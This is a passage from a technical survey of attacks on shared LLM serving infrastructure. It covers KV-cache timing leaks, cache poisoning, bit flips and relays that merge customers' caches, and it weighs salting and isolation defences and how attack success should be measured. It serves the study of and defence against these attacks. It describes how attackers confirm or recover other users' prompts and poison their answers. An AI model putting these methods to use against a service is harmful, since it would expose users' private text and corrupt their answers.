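Random delays also protect less than they appear to. Addagada's KVGov can add timing noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which in simulation cut the success of a PromptPeek-style attack from 100 percent to below 1 percent. But the simulated attacker compared response times, whereas PromptPeek used the order of responses. An attacker with several listeners can also reduce the noise by averaging. If they compare the averages of two groups of eight responses, the standard deviation of the difference is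 20 × √(2/8) = 10 milliseconds, while a 1,024-token cache hit shifts the responses by about 69 milliseconds. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, 9 to 16 times the shift they were hiding.

KVGov's main protection is a secret salt for each account, which the listeners do not defeat, so it doesn't depend on this noise. Addagada also proposes applying the salt only from the point where a prompt departs from a shared template, and estimates that this would keep 93 percent of the saving. An attacker could still learn that someone had used the template, which matters only if its use is revealing.

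CacheSolidarity records who created each cache entry. The first time another user hits an entry, the system allows the reuse but flags the entry, then blocks other users from reusing anything that comes after it. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 percent more cache reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. The system protected 96 percent of test prompts that contained private information.

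Pennas and colleagues state two exceptions: secrets in the first cache entry and attackers whose first guess is right. The first hit that the listeners detected falls under the second exception. Assuming the attacker has to guess the hidden words, Pennas and colleagues estimate that the first guess would succeed for only 1.5 to 5 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset. But an attacker who wants to confirm a text they already have can always do so on the first try. A separate leak can occur when a victim's request leaves a flag that changes how much of a later probe hits. Their proof does not cover this leak because it compares only caches with identical flags.

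CacheSolidarity can also turn its protection off when load makes hits and misses hard to tell apart. That could be a mistake, since the listeners detected hits at loads where the probe's own timing revealed almost nothing. Sun and Xiao could not test this feature because it is missing from the public code, so they kept the protection on throughout.

SafeKV keeps each new cache entry private until a set of detectors finds nothing sensitive in it. Chu and colleagues report that it reaches up to 2.66 times the throughput of fully separate caches. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description and found that their version protected 97 percent of prompts with private information but missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly". CachePrune also shares only text it classifies as not sensitive, but even its strictest setting shares retrieved documents, and the choice of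 document can reveal what the user asked. Sun and Xiao ran neither system, but they argue that an attacker can confirm any text that remains shareable, which is a serious failure if the service promises to hide what people read and a smaller one if it promises only to protect personal details.

### Any benefit is also a signal

Any cache that saves time across tenants violates noninterference if timing counts as something a tenant can observe. Sun and Xiao prove that, under any design, there is a limit on how much a tenant can gain for a given amount of leakage.

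Suppose *k* other accounts send or hold a certain text, and the one-shot advantage is at most *ε*. Measure the tenant's benefit on a scale of length *R*, such as waiting time capped at *R* seconds. The theorem then limits the tenant's average gain from those accounts' copies of the text:

gain ≤ *R* · *k* · *ε*

The proof replaces the text with fresh text in one account at a time. Each replacement changes what the tenant sees by at most *ε*, since otherwise the tenant could detect that account's text too easily. After *k* replacements, no other account contains the text, so the tenant can gain nothing from those accounts.

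If waiting time is capped at two seconds, ten other accounts have the text and *ε* is 0.001, the average gain is at most 0.02 seconds. With 1,000 other accounts, the limit rises to two seconds, which the cap already imposes. For very popular texts, the theorem therefore allows a large benefit with little leakage about each account, though Sun and Xiao do not offer a mechanism that achieves this. When *ε* is zero, the tenant gains nothing however many others have the text. The theorem applies to tenants within the rate budget. Whether a provider could safely pass the benefit on to larger customers is an open question.

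### What zero leakage costs

A provider can in principle hide cache hits completely and still avoid the repeated computation. In Sun and Xiao's design, the engine runs alongside a simulated copy of its scheduler that treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. The real engine skips the cached work, then holds each result until the simulated scheduler would have released it. Tenants see the same timing they would if accounts shared no cache, and the provider gets idle GPU time, which saves energy.

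The proof covers a single server and requires batch-invariant kernels and exact release times. Exact timing is hard to achieve. In one test, the engine released each step's results at a fixed deadline, but a hit left idle time, after which steps ran faster and missed their deadlines less often. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a margin of 2 percent. A margin of 5 percent hid the difference, but when the test was repeated with different calibration, some margins of similar size still leaked.

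The provider also has to know how long the skipped work would have taken. If it knows this only approximately, it has to extend every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Suppose every step might contain a hit, a full step takes 156 milliseconds, and the provider is uncertain by 0.77 percent, or 1.2 milliseconds. The added pauses then cancel the 68 milliseconds saved by one 1,024-token hit after 57 steps, or about nine seconds. Across the range of uncertainties that Sun and Xiao consider, this takes between 0.4 and 50 seconds, and the pauses keep accumulating while the server is busy. More frequent hits would spread the added delay over more hits, but a provider with exact timings would add less delay.

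For services that need isolation, Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain. In Addagada's measurements, computing a secret salt added about 1.3 microseconds per request. Losing cache sharing causes most of the slowdown. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches for each user raised the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one.

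## What counts as a successful compromise?

Researchers can compare timing-leak attacks by their one-shot advantage, which accounts for the attacker's false alarms, but they have no common measure for attacks that alter answers. Some count an attack as successful if one word of the victim's answer changes, and others only if the victim receives the exact falsehood the attacker wanted. Both groups call their result an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker met a stated goal.

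### Thresholds for success

The table lists the thresholds for each property from weakest to strongest.

| Property | The attack succeeds if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The victim's output changes at all | The April study of bit flips by Yamamoto and Matsuura |
| Integrity | The output becomes wrong | The sum of 1 and 1 in the test by Hayes and colleagues |
| Integrity | The output is the one the attacker chose | The false answers in HIJACKKV |
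| Integrity | The output does harm and the victim does not notice | BlockJack's less urgent medical advice |
| Confidentiality | The attacker confirms that a text is in the cache | The listeners of Sun and Xiao |
| Confidentiality | The attacker recovers one field | The diagnosis leaked by BlockJack |
| Confidentiality | The attacker recovers a whole prompt | The spelled-out words that Yona and colleagues recovered |
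| Availability | Other users' requests slow down measurably | Older attacks that force very long answers |
| Availability | Other users wait many seconds or minutes | Fill and Squeeze |
| Availability | The service stops | GPUThor's memory errors, which forced a reset |

Each step up the integrity scale requires more evidence. Researchers can detect a change just by comparing two texts. They need a reference answer to call an output wrong, and a target fixed in advance to call it the attacker's choice. To say that harm went unnoticed, they have to judge what a reader would notice.

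An attack can meet a strong threshold without meeting every weaker one. For example, an attacker can make a poisoned answer recommend a competitor without making the answer false. A bit flip can cause a harmful, unnoticed error that the attacker did not choose. Two thresholds can also coincide. For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues set HIJACKKV's target to the opposite of the correct answer, so every wrong yes or no was also the attacker's chosen answer.

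The confidentiality thresholds measure how much text the attacker learns, not how much damage follows. Confirming that someone sent a particular legal document could be worse than recovering a whole request for a recipe. The damage also depends on what else the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues point out that a list of patients could help an attacker link a leaked diagnosis to a person. A success rate for single tokens overstates success for whole texts. If errors were independent, an attacker with the 89 percent token accuracy that Song and colleagues reported would recover 12 tokens in a row only about 25 percent of the time (0.89¹²).

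For availability, the result depends on whose requests slow down and on the statistic used, and either the average or the 99th percentile alone would mislead. In the main test of Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B, Wang, Fan and colleagues measured an average time to first token of 11 seconds for other users, but a 99th percentile of 400 seconds, so a few users waited more than six minutes. With an older attack on a DeepSeek model, the average was 1.07 seconds and the 99th percentile only 0.56 seconds, because the longest waits fell on fewer than one request in a hundred.

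### How often a changed answer is wrong

In November 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the gap between the two weakest integrity thresholds. Their April study had counted changed answers, and the new one also checked whether those answers were still correct.

Every request to the model, Qwen3-8B, began with the same instructions for a software company's support assistant, which filled six shared cache blocks. The researchers picked 30 stored values at random from these blocks and used software to flip a bit in each. They tested bit 6, where a flip changes the number by a quarter to a half, and bit 15, where a flip changes its sign. They call one flip applied to one question a draw, and the main results cover 94,170 draws for each bit.

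The questions came from three public collections: MBPP+ (Python programming problems), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and TriviaQA (trivia with short answers). A fourth set contained borderline medical requests, which the assistant's instructions told it to refuse. The researchers counted only draws in which the model's answer was correct before the flip, and measured two rates:

- *T* is the probability that a correct answer changes.
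- *h* is the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong.

Since an answer cannot become wrong without changing, *h*/*T* is the share of changes that do harm, and

*h* = *T* × (*h*/*T*).

The table gives the results for bit 6, and those for bit 15 were almost the same. The TriviaQA row covers the "held-out" questions, which the researchers added to test predictions they had made from an earlier set.

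| Task | *T* | *h*/*T* (95% interval) | *h* | Per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.13 | 0.023 (0 to 0.062) | 0.003 | 130 change, 3 become wrong |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.060 (0.046 to 0.076) | 0.038 | 640 change, 38 become wrong |
| TriviaQA, held-out | 0.0053 | 0.59 (0.40 to 0.76) | 0.003 | 5 change, 3 become wrong |

TriviaQA has by far the most harm per change, but MMLU-Pro has about twelve times as much harm per request. Multiplying changes per request by harm per change gives 0.64 × 0.060 ≈ 0.038 for MMLU-Pro and 0.0053 × 0.59 ≈ 0.003 for TriviaQA. MBPP+ answers changed about 25 times as often as TriviaQA answers but became wrong about equally often. Answer length probably explains much of this. A trivia answer is a few words long, so a change usually means a different answer, whereas a program can change in many ways and still pass its tests.

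Although these rates are small, they apply to every request that uses the damaged block. Of 5,000 requests that the model would otherwise answer correctly, a flip would spoil about 15 at TriviaQA's rate and about 190 at MMLU-Pro's. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traffic records from one large provider in which blocks of system prompts remained in use for up to 1,200 minutes.

Nearly all the harm fell on questions the model was unsure about. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question without a flip and called the question fragile if any answer was wrong. On held-out TriviaQA, 11 percent of the questions were fragile, and all 204 harmful draws fell on them. On MMLU-Pro, fragile questions accounted for half of all draws and 627 of the 659 harmful ones. An operator could therefore estimate a service's exposure by sampling answers to its usual requests, provided someone can score them. The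 estimate would miss some fragile questions, because a question the model answers correctly 95 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance (0.95¹⁶) of being answered correctly in all 16 samples.

The scoring rules also affect *h*. TriviaQA's scoring counts "Tamar River" as wrong where the accepted answer is "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura judged the answers themselves, the harmful share of changes fell from 0.59 to 0.47. On MMLU-Pro, 303 of the 659 harmful draws counted as wrong because the model never closed the tag around its final answer. A simple format check would catch those, so the rate is about 0.021 instead of 0.038 under the strictest threshold, which counts only harm that goes unnoticed.

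On the medical requests, 11 of the 30 flips at bit 6 led the model to refuse, as instructed, but then make a medical claim. In one case, it said redness could indicate an infection that needs treatment. All of this harm came from two requests.

### Comparison with ordinary variation

Answers also change when nobody attacks. In the batch comparison by Yamamoto and Matsuura, changing only the other requests in the batch altered 11% of the MBPP+ answers and 17% of the medical ones, about as many as a flip, but made none wrong. Counting changed answers would therefore hardly distinguish a flip from normal traffic on these two tasks. On MMLU-Pro, changing the other requests made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip, so it could account for about two fifths of the apparent harm.

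With one comparison per question, the MMLU-Pro baseline is only 9 errors in 605 questions. A rough 95 percent interval for that error rate is 0.8 to 2.8 percent, just below the 2.9 to 4.9 percent for a flip.

The number of draws makes the MMLU-Pro result look even weaker. The main measurements used fresh requests, for which the engine had cached none of the user's text. They include 17,160 MMLU-Pro draws per bit, or 572 questions for each of the 30 flips. The model had answered 605 questions correctly when the researchers selected them, so 33 of these, or 5.5 percent, must have gone wrong before any flip, which is more than the 3.8 percent that went wrong after one. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the model did not repeat on a second run.

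Repeated runs under fixed conditions without a flip gave identical answers, so the flips caused the errors that the researchers attribute to them. It is less clear whether the flips would leave users worse off than in normal operation, especially as *h* does not count wrong answers that a flip corrects.

TriviaQA gives clearer evidence, even though its error rates are tiny. The number of draws implies that all 2,160 held-out questions stayed correct without a flip, so the true error rate without a flip is probably below 0.14 percent. The interval for the error rate with a flip begins higher, at 0.17 percent.

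The baseline depends on the task. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study from October 2026, scored the same instruction in several runs. Answers to up to 9.8 percent of school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong, compared with about 1 percent for short classification questions. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 61.0 and 64.3 percent because switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

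A quick check can miss such variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt alone and in four different batches, and only a batch of eight identical copies changed the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers also varied with the type and number of GPUs, and varied less when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers. A baseline should therefore be measured with the same tasks, hardware and number format as the attack.

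An integrity claim should subtract that baseline:

excess harm = Pr[bad output | attack] − Pr[bad output | ordinary neighbours]

The one-shot advantage has the same form. The correction matters most at the weakest threshold, because ordinary variation often changes an answer but rarely produces the specific falsehood an attacker wants.

### Is any influence a breach?

Under the strict definition, noninterference, any change that one tenant causes in another's answer is a breach, even if the new answer is just as good. Engineers can test for this without reference answers, which a live service rarely has. Because *h* can never exceed *T*, an engine that prevents every such change also prevents this kind of harm, including on tasks that nobody has studied.

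A change can also cause harm when the answer stays correct. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists software regression tests and automated grading among the uses that assume a prompt always gives the same output. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that harmed answers look like ordinary errors, so an operator cannot easily identify them afterwards.

The main objection to this definition is that it puts almost every shared service in breach all the time, usually because of harmless requests from other users. Providers do not promise consistency. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. Counting changed outputs is also a poor way to rank dangers, because it would put MBPP+ far above TriviaQA even though a flip does about the same harm per request on both.

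The strict definition therefore works better as a design goal than as a measure of an attack. If an engine guarantees that answers do not depend on other tenants, any change breaks the guarantee. On an ordinary engine, the excess harm and the attacker's control over it are more informative. Yamamoto and Matsuura rate their own attack's effect on integrity as low because the attacker cannot choose which answers go wrong or what they contain. An attack that let someone choose one answer, such as the approval of a payment, would deserve a higher rating even if it succeeded less often.

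### What a success rate leaves out

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless. Their criticism is about jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), but it applies equally to shared serving. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, which is well defined only if researchers specify what counts as success, which targets the attack is meant for, and what resources the attacker has.

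The choice of targets can raise the rate considerably. In BlockJack's medical tests, the share of answers that recommended less urgent care fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when the attacker described a somewhat more serious complaint instead of a harmless one. Testing few targets also makes the rate less precise. With 50 questions, as in the CacheAttack tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a rate of 86 percent is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

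Many rates also leave out part of the attack. Liang and colleagues report how often poisoned entries match a victim's question, but only for entries that already contain the attacker's answer. To get the rate for the whole attack, they multiply this by the chance of creating such an entry:

| Attack on an undefended cache | Entry contains the attacker's answer | Entry matches the victim's question | Both |
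|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic poisoning | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Key collision | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Key collision succeeds more often overall, although semantic poisoning has the higher match rate. Liang and colleagues use "injection success rate" for the first number in each row, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it for the share of victims who receive an answer that shows the attack's effect. Their figure of more than 82 percent already includes the match, so multiplying it by their hit rate would count the match twice. Neither paper's rate includes the chance that a real user asks the target question while the entry is in the cache.

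The number of attempts can matter more than the method. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89 percent with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31 percent with one. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests to an older model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88 percent on the same model, although with a different judge.

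The success rate also depends on the unit counted. BlockJack's physical attack on confidentiality succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts but only 18 percent of the hammering intervals within them, and its attack on integrity in 8 of 10 attempts but only 51 percent of intervals. The rate per attempt is more useful for judging what a patient attacker can achieve, and the rate per interval for judging the effort required. Even the rate per interval omits the earlier step of finding suitable memory. Bits flipped in 326 memory regions, but only 24 of these suited the attack, and all the intervals come from those 24.

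Finally, someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is *α*, and a judge accepts a share *p* of real successes and a share *f* of failures, the reported rate will on average be

*p* · *α* + *f* · (1 − *α*).

With a true rate of 5 percent, *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the reported rate is 14 percent, almost three times the true rate. The overestimate is largest when successes are rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. Judges can also disagree. One of BlockJack's five judges decided that 54 percent of the altered answers still fitted the victim's question, while another decided that 92 percent did. All five had done well at recognising answers written for a different patient, but the altered answers were harder to judge because they mixed two patients' complaints.

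## Who is the victim, and which attacks are in scope for a given service?

A clinic chain might build a health assistant on a commercial model. The chain has one account with the model's provider, and thousands of patients send questions through it. An attack on this service could harm four kinds of victim.

| Victim | What they could lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another account at the provider | Private prompts, correct answers, timely service | A company whose confidential text a stranger confirms |
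| An end user of the application | The same, to someone using the same application | A patient who receives an answer another patient poisoned |
| The application's developer | Secret instructions, money, customers' trust | The chatbot whose system prompt Early Bird partly recovered |
| The service's operator | Working hardware and capacity | The owner of a GPU that memory errors force to reset |

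Papers often use "tenant" without specifying which of these it means. Zhou and colleagues use it for the developer, so their boundary between tenants separates the clinic from other companies. None of their five boundaries separates one patient from another.

Isolating accounts also fails to separate users who share one. If a provider's cache keys include the account *a*(*u*) through which user *u* connects, users *u* and *v* can share entries whenever *a*(*u*) = *a*(*v*). All the clinic's patients connect through one account, so the provider treats them as a single customer, and they can share cache entries even when its isolation works as designed.

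What a patient can do with this depends on the application. The patient writes only the question, which the application puts after its own instruction, and sees only the answer and the delay. The patient can test a guess without knowing the instruction, because the application supplies it. A short question saves too little work to detect easily, but a long pasted document might save enough.

### From shared caches to separate accounts

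In 2024, providers often did not isolate accounts from each other either. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 17 providers by comparing response times. They first tested whether a prompt got a faster response when the same user repeated it, then tested for partial matches and sharing between users. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache across users. The other nine might also have had caches that saved too little time to measure.

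*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since limited sharing to an account or organisation. The table shows the boundaries that providers and projects now document.

| Service | Who can share a cache by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone in one organisation |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Everyone in one Azure subscription |
| Anthropic, called directly | Everyone in one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
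| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Everyone in one organisation |
| Fireworks | Everyone in one account |
| vLLM | Everyone on the engine, unless requests carry salts |

The first row has been OpenAI's policy since it introduced prompt caching. *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024) said that only members of the same organisation could access shared caches, and OpenAI also ruled out sharing between organisations. Microsoft likewise promises not to share caches between Azure subscriptions. The Anthropic rows come from *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which compared providers' documentation in August 2026. Anthropic also lets a customer restrict an API key to one workspace. Sun and Xiao note that Fireworks and vLLM both give timing attacks as their reason for offering isolation.

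Whether a service caches prompts by default also determines who is exposed. OpenAI caches eligible prompts automatically. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, developers using the Messages API have to request caching, while Anthropic's Managed Agents product always uses it.

### Relays that merge their customers

Many customers reach a model through a relay, also called a gateway, which offers several providers' models through one interface. A relay gives each customer a separate key but often forwards everyone's requests under its own account with the provider. OpenRouter, a commercial relay, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

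Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent random prompts of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker sent prompts with the same first 95 percent. All three providers kept the accounts separate when Fahey called them directly. They showed sharing between the accounts when Fahey used OpenRouter's default mode, but not when each customer supplied their own provider key.

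The strength of this evidence varies by provider. Groq reported cache hits in 100 percent of the tests between accounts, while Fireworks' response times revealed the sharing. For OpenAI, only 4.8 percent of the attacker's requests hit the cache, far below the 50 percent threshold Fahey had set for detection. Still, random prompts of that length do not match by chance, so even a few hits show some sharing.

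Sun, Cai and colleagues then looked for the step at which relays stop distinguishing between customers. In their basic test, one customer sends a new random text and a second customer sends the same text. The first customer then repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. Providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, and a leak gives counts such as 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 for the four requests. If the first customer's repeat misses the cache, the test is inconclusive, because the cache may not have stored anything.

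They ran this test on five open-source gateways. None ties a customer to a particular provider credential by default, and three choose a credential separately for each request. An operator who buys more credentials for such a gateway spreads each customer's text across more caches. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways leaked information between those customers, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic.

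Sun and colleagues examined 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter. They found leaks for 12 models and no leak for one on the route they tested. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models with leaks accounted for 33.7 percent of the token volume of the models they considered and 7.1 percent of OpenRouter's total. These percentages measure the models' popularity, not the share of requests at risk, because a leak on one route does not show that every request for that model is exposed.

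The attacker in this study reads the provider's token count and doesn't need to measure response times. In a separate set of 380 timing measurements, response times distinguished cache hits from misses barely better than chance, though the measurements did not isolate the time to first token. An evaluator who assumed that attackers can observe only delays could therefore have judged a relay safe even though its billing data exposed the leak.

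In most of these results, the attacker confirms a text they already have. On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known candidates. This took 128 attack requests, or 258 with the controls. They estimate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests with 2,048 candidates for each word. They found no stable setting for recovering arbitrary text.

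### Why a relay cannot simply buy more accounts

A relay could separate its customers by giving each one a different provider account or workspace, but the supply is limited. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. If a relay divides *N* customers evenly among *D* separate caches, the number of pairs that still share one is

*D* × (*N*/*D*)(*N*/*D* − 1) / 2.

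If 1,000 customers are split evenly across 100 workspaces, each workspace has ten customers, and 4,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs share a cache. That is under 1 percent, but each customer still shares a cache with nine others. An attacker also learns more from a cache hit in a small group, because one of only nine other customers must have sent the text.

Alternatively, the relay can tag each request with a value that identifies the customer, much as a cache salt does. OpenAI accepts such a value, called a prompt cache key. Sun and colleagues had one gateway compute it from the authenticated customer's identity and a secret. In three tests, the second customer never hit the first customer's cached text, while the first customer's own repeats always hit. When customers could choose the value, an attacker who chose the victim's value hit the victim's cached text every time. The relay must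 therefore set the value and ignore any that the customer supplies.

At the time of that test, OpenAI described the key as a way to route requests, and neither Fahey nor Sun and colleagues regarded it as a security boundary. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing it as a value that "separates cache reuse between groups of requests" and helps prevent users from probing each other's cache hits. The clinic can therefore use keys to divide its own account by patient. However, OpenAI also says separate keys can be used for separate "cache accounting". If they separate only the reported counts, response times could still reveal a hit, and only new measurements on current models can show whether they do.

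### Salts that disappear between engines

A salt can fail in a similar way inside a single provider's system. Large services connect several copies of an engine to common storage, so that one copy can reuse attention keys and values another has computed. The engine includes the salt in its own cache keys, but the software that connects it to the storage computes new cache keys, often from just the tokens and a few model details, without the salt.

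*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines three such connectors for vLLM: LMCache, vLLM's own file-based store and Mooncake. None received the salt. In one experiment, a victim used a secret salt on one engine, and an attacker without that salt timed candidate prompts on another. The attacker identified the victim's prompt every time among up to ten candidates and 93 percent of the time among 100, where guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time. The attack stopped working when heavy load saturated the storage.

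The result depends on the software version. The vLLM experiments used version 0.9.2, which is well over a year old, and LMCache's current documentation describes support for salts. SGLang release 0.5.8.post1 lost the salt, but release 0.5.20 kept it. An operator therefore has to test the whole path a request takes, including the storage, instead of relying on the engine's documentation.

### Wrong state with no attacker

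The connectors also omitted how the service had computed the stored keys and values. Many services run one base model with several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise the model for different customers. The same text produces different keys and values under different adapters. If the storage key contains only the text and the base model's name, a request that uses one adapter can load keys and values computed with another.

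Song, Cao and colleagues tested this with two adapters trained to give opposite judgements of the same reviews. Even with no attacker, accuracy fell from 94 to 64 percent when requests for one adapter loaded the other's state. The adapters were an extreme choice, however. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared storage, 18 of 20 prompts loaded the wrong model's state, but accuracy on the researchers' test stayed at 94 percent.

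The same thing can happen after an update, when a model with new weights loads state computed with the old ones. With two versions trained to disagree, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points in a model with half a billion parameters and by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in one with 32 billion. Newly started engines are most at risk because their own caches are empty. In one simulated update, a new engine loaded outdated state for all 100 test requests and answered 73 percent correctly, compared with 92 percent after the researchers fixed the keys.

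How often this happens in normal operation depends on how the service distributes requests. In a test with four engines, about 10 percent of requests loaded state from a different configuration when the service balanced load across the engines, and almost none did when it kept sending similar requests to the same engine. The engines differed only in the numerical precision of their weights, which changed the wording of answers without measurably reducing accuracy.

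The remedy is a rule for storage keys. Let *x* be the text and *c* the configuration, including the adapter, the version of the weights and the salt. For any two configurations *c*₁ and *c*₂,

Key(*x*, *c*₁) ≠ Key(*x*, *c*₂)

whenever the two would produce different keys and values, or the two requests may not share. Song, Cao and colleagues built this into vLLM and SGLang. It stopped every case of wrong reuse they had found and changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds, which was within normal variation. Storage grew with the number of configurations, from 214 to 856 megabytes in a test with four.

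### Should a threat model cover accidents?

A threat model usually includes an attacker with a goal, so it would exclude a mix-up between two honest customers' adapters. The integrity condition from noninterference compares what the victim observes with and without the other party's requests. It doesn't depend on intent, so it can cover such a mix-up.

That condition is a reasonable test of which accidents are in scope. If the adapters belong to different tenants, deleting one tenant's requests would also remove the wrong state, so the mix-up is a breach of isolation. If an update causes the fault, it could also affect a service's only tenant, who would load state from their own earlier request. That is a reliability problem the operator should fix, but it is not evidence about how well tenants are separated.

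There is a good argument for estimating the risks of accidents and attacks separately. Accidents happen as often as ordinary traffic causes them, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it, so a single rate for both would be hard to interpret. But excluding accidents from the threat model can miss failures that an attacker could cause deliberately. For example, a tenant who can supply an adapter could use a hostile one to process a text that other customers often send. Song, Cao and colleagues did not test this attack, but the failure they found would allow it if the service accepted adapters from tenants.

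It therefore makes sense to define isolation without reference to intent, and then describe attackers and accidents separately as ways of breaking it.

### One deployment, three designs

Suppose the clinic moves its assistant to a hosting company that runs one vLLM engine for several customers. The victim is a patient. Three other people might interfere:

- a fellow patient, who uses the same assistant
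- a stranger, who has a different account with the hosting company
- a neighbour, who runs their own programs on the same GPU

We assume that the engine uses exact prefix matching and a strong hash function, that its model doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, and that the clinic's server sets the salts. We also assume that all requests go through this one engine, which has no shared storage behind it.

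If all users share one cache, a fellow patient on the same account and a stranger on another account can both confirm whether someone has recently sent a particular long text. Salting the cache per account prevents the stranger from doing this, and salting it per end user also prevents the fellow patient.

The last step requires much more computation and memory. Suppose the clinic's instruction is 2,000 tokens and each of 1,000 patients asks five separate questions of 100 tokens while the cache holds their entries. With a salt per account, the engine processes the instruction once, for a total of 2,000 + 5,000 × 100 = 502,000 tokens. With a salt per patient, it processes the instruction 1,000 times, for a total of 2.5 million tokens. At 128 kibibytes per token, 1,000 copies of the instruction would also take up about 244 gibibytes, so the engine would probably evict many of them and have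 to process the instruction again for later questions.

The clinic can avoid most of this cost by applying the patient's salt only after the shared instruction, as Addagada proposes for templates. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from public conversations, each placed after a coding assistant's published instructions. Separating customers completely cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything, while sharing only the published instructions added 1.7 to 2.5 percent. The shared part must end at a block boundary, or private tokens could end up in a shared block.

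Separate copies of the instruction also make the service easier to slow down, because an attacker who wants to fill the memory, as in Fill and Squeeze, has less left to fill. If 50 patients' requests run at once and share the instruction, they occupy 2,000 + 50 × 100 = 7,000 tokens of cache. With separate copies, they occupy 50 × (2,000 + 100) = 105,000 tokens, about a third of a 40-gibibyte cache.

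Salts in the engine do not affect a semantic cache, which is usually a separate program. If the clinic gives every patient a salt but keeps one shared semantic cache, one patient can still poison another's answers, as in the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues.

If the service adds position-independent reuse, a fellow patient could use HIJACKKV to influence the answers of others who paste in a popular leaflet. If the chunk keys include a salt, the effect should be confined to users who share it.

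If a service shares its GPU with strangers, a neighbour doesn't need a matching salt to attack it, because a memory fault bypasses the cache lookup. Giving each patient a separate copy of the instruction limits a targeted attack, because a single flipped bit can then affect only one patient instead of all of them. Random memory errors would still do about the same total harm, since the extra copies occupy more memory and are more likely to be hit. Salts don't limit BlockJack, because a changed block-table entry can point to any tenant's block.

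The table assumes that any semantic cache and any position-independent reuse follow the same boundaries as the salts. "Tested" means a study ran the attack or the defence with this kind of sharing, and "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the mechanism works. An attack is out of scope in all three designs if the service lacks the feature in the second column.

| Attack | Feature it needs | One cache for everyone | Salt per account | Salt per end user | What would exclude it |
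|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a cached text | Prefix cache | Stranger or patient (tested) | Patient (tested on relays) | Nobody (tested on one gateway) | A salt in every lookup, including in common storage |
| Key collision | Prefix cache | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | The strong hash function assumed here |
| Poisoned answer | Semantic cache | Patient (tested) or stranger (inferred) | Patient (tested) | Nobody (inferred) | No sharing of finished answers |
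| Poisoned passage | Position-independent reuse | Stranger or patient (tested) | Patient (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Computing each passage on its own |
| Flipped value in a cached block | GPU shared with strangers | Neighbour, against all patients (simulated) | Neighbour, against all patients (inferred) | Neighbour, against one patient per flip (inferred) | No outside programs on the hardware |
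| Changed block-table entry | GPU shared with strangers | Neighbour who also has an account (tested on a CPU, with help) | The same (inferred) | The same (inferred) | No outside programs, or validation of block assignments |
| Filling the memory | Shared engine | Stranger or patient (tested) | Stranger or patient (inferred) | Stranger or patient (inferred) | Plentiful memory, or a limit on each person's share |
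| Displacing tokens from experts | Limited places at experts | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | The model assumed here, which has no such limit |

Stricter salts remove attackers only from the rows about shared cache entries, not from those about hardware or capacity. Even there, they work only if every component uses them. If the hosting company later added a second engine and connected both engines to storage that ignored salts, the first row would revert to "stranger or patient" in all three designs.

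### What these threat models usually exclude

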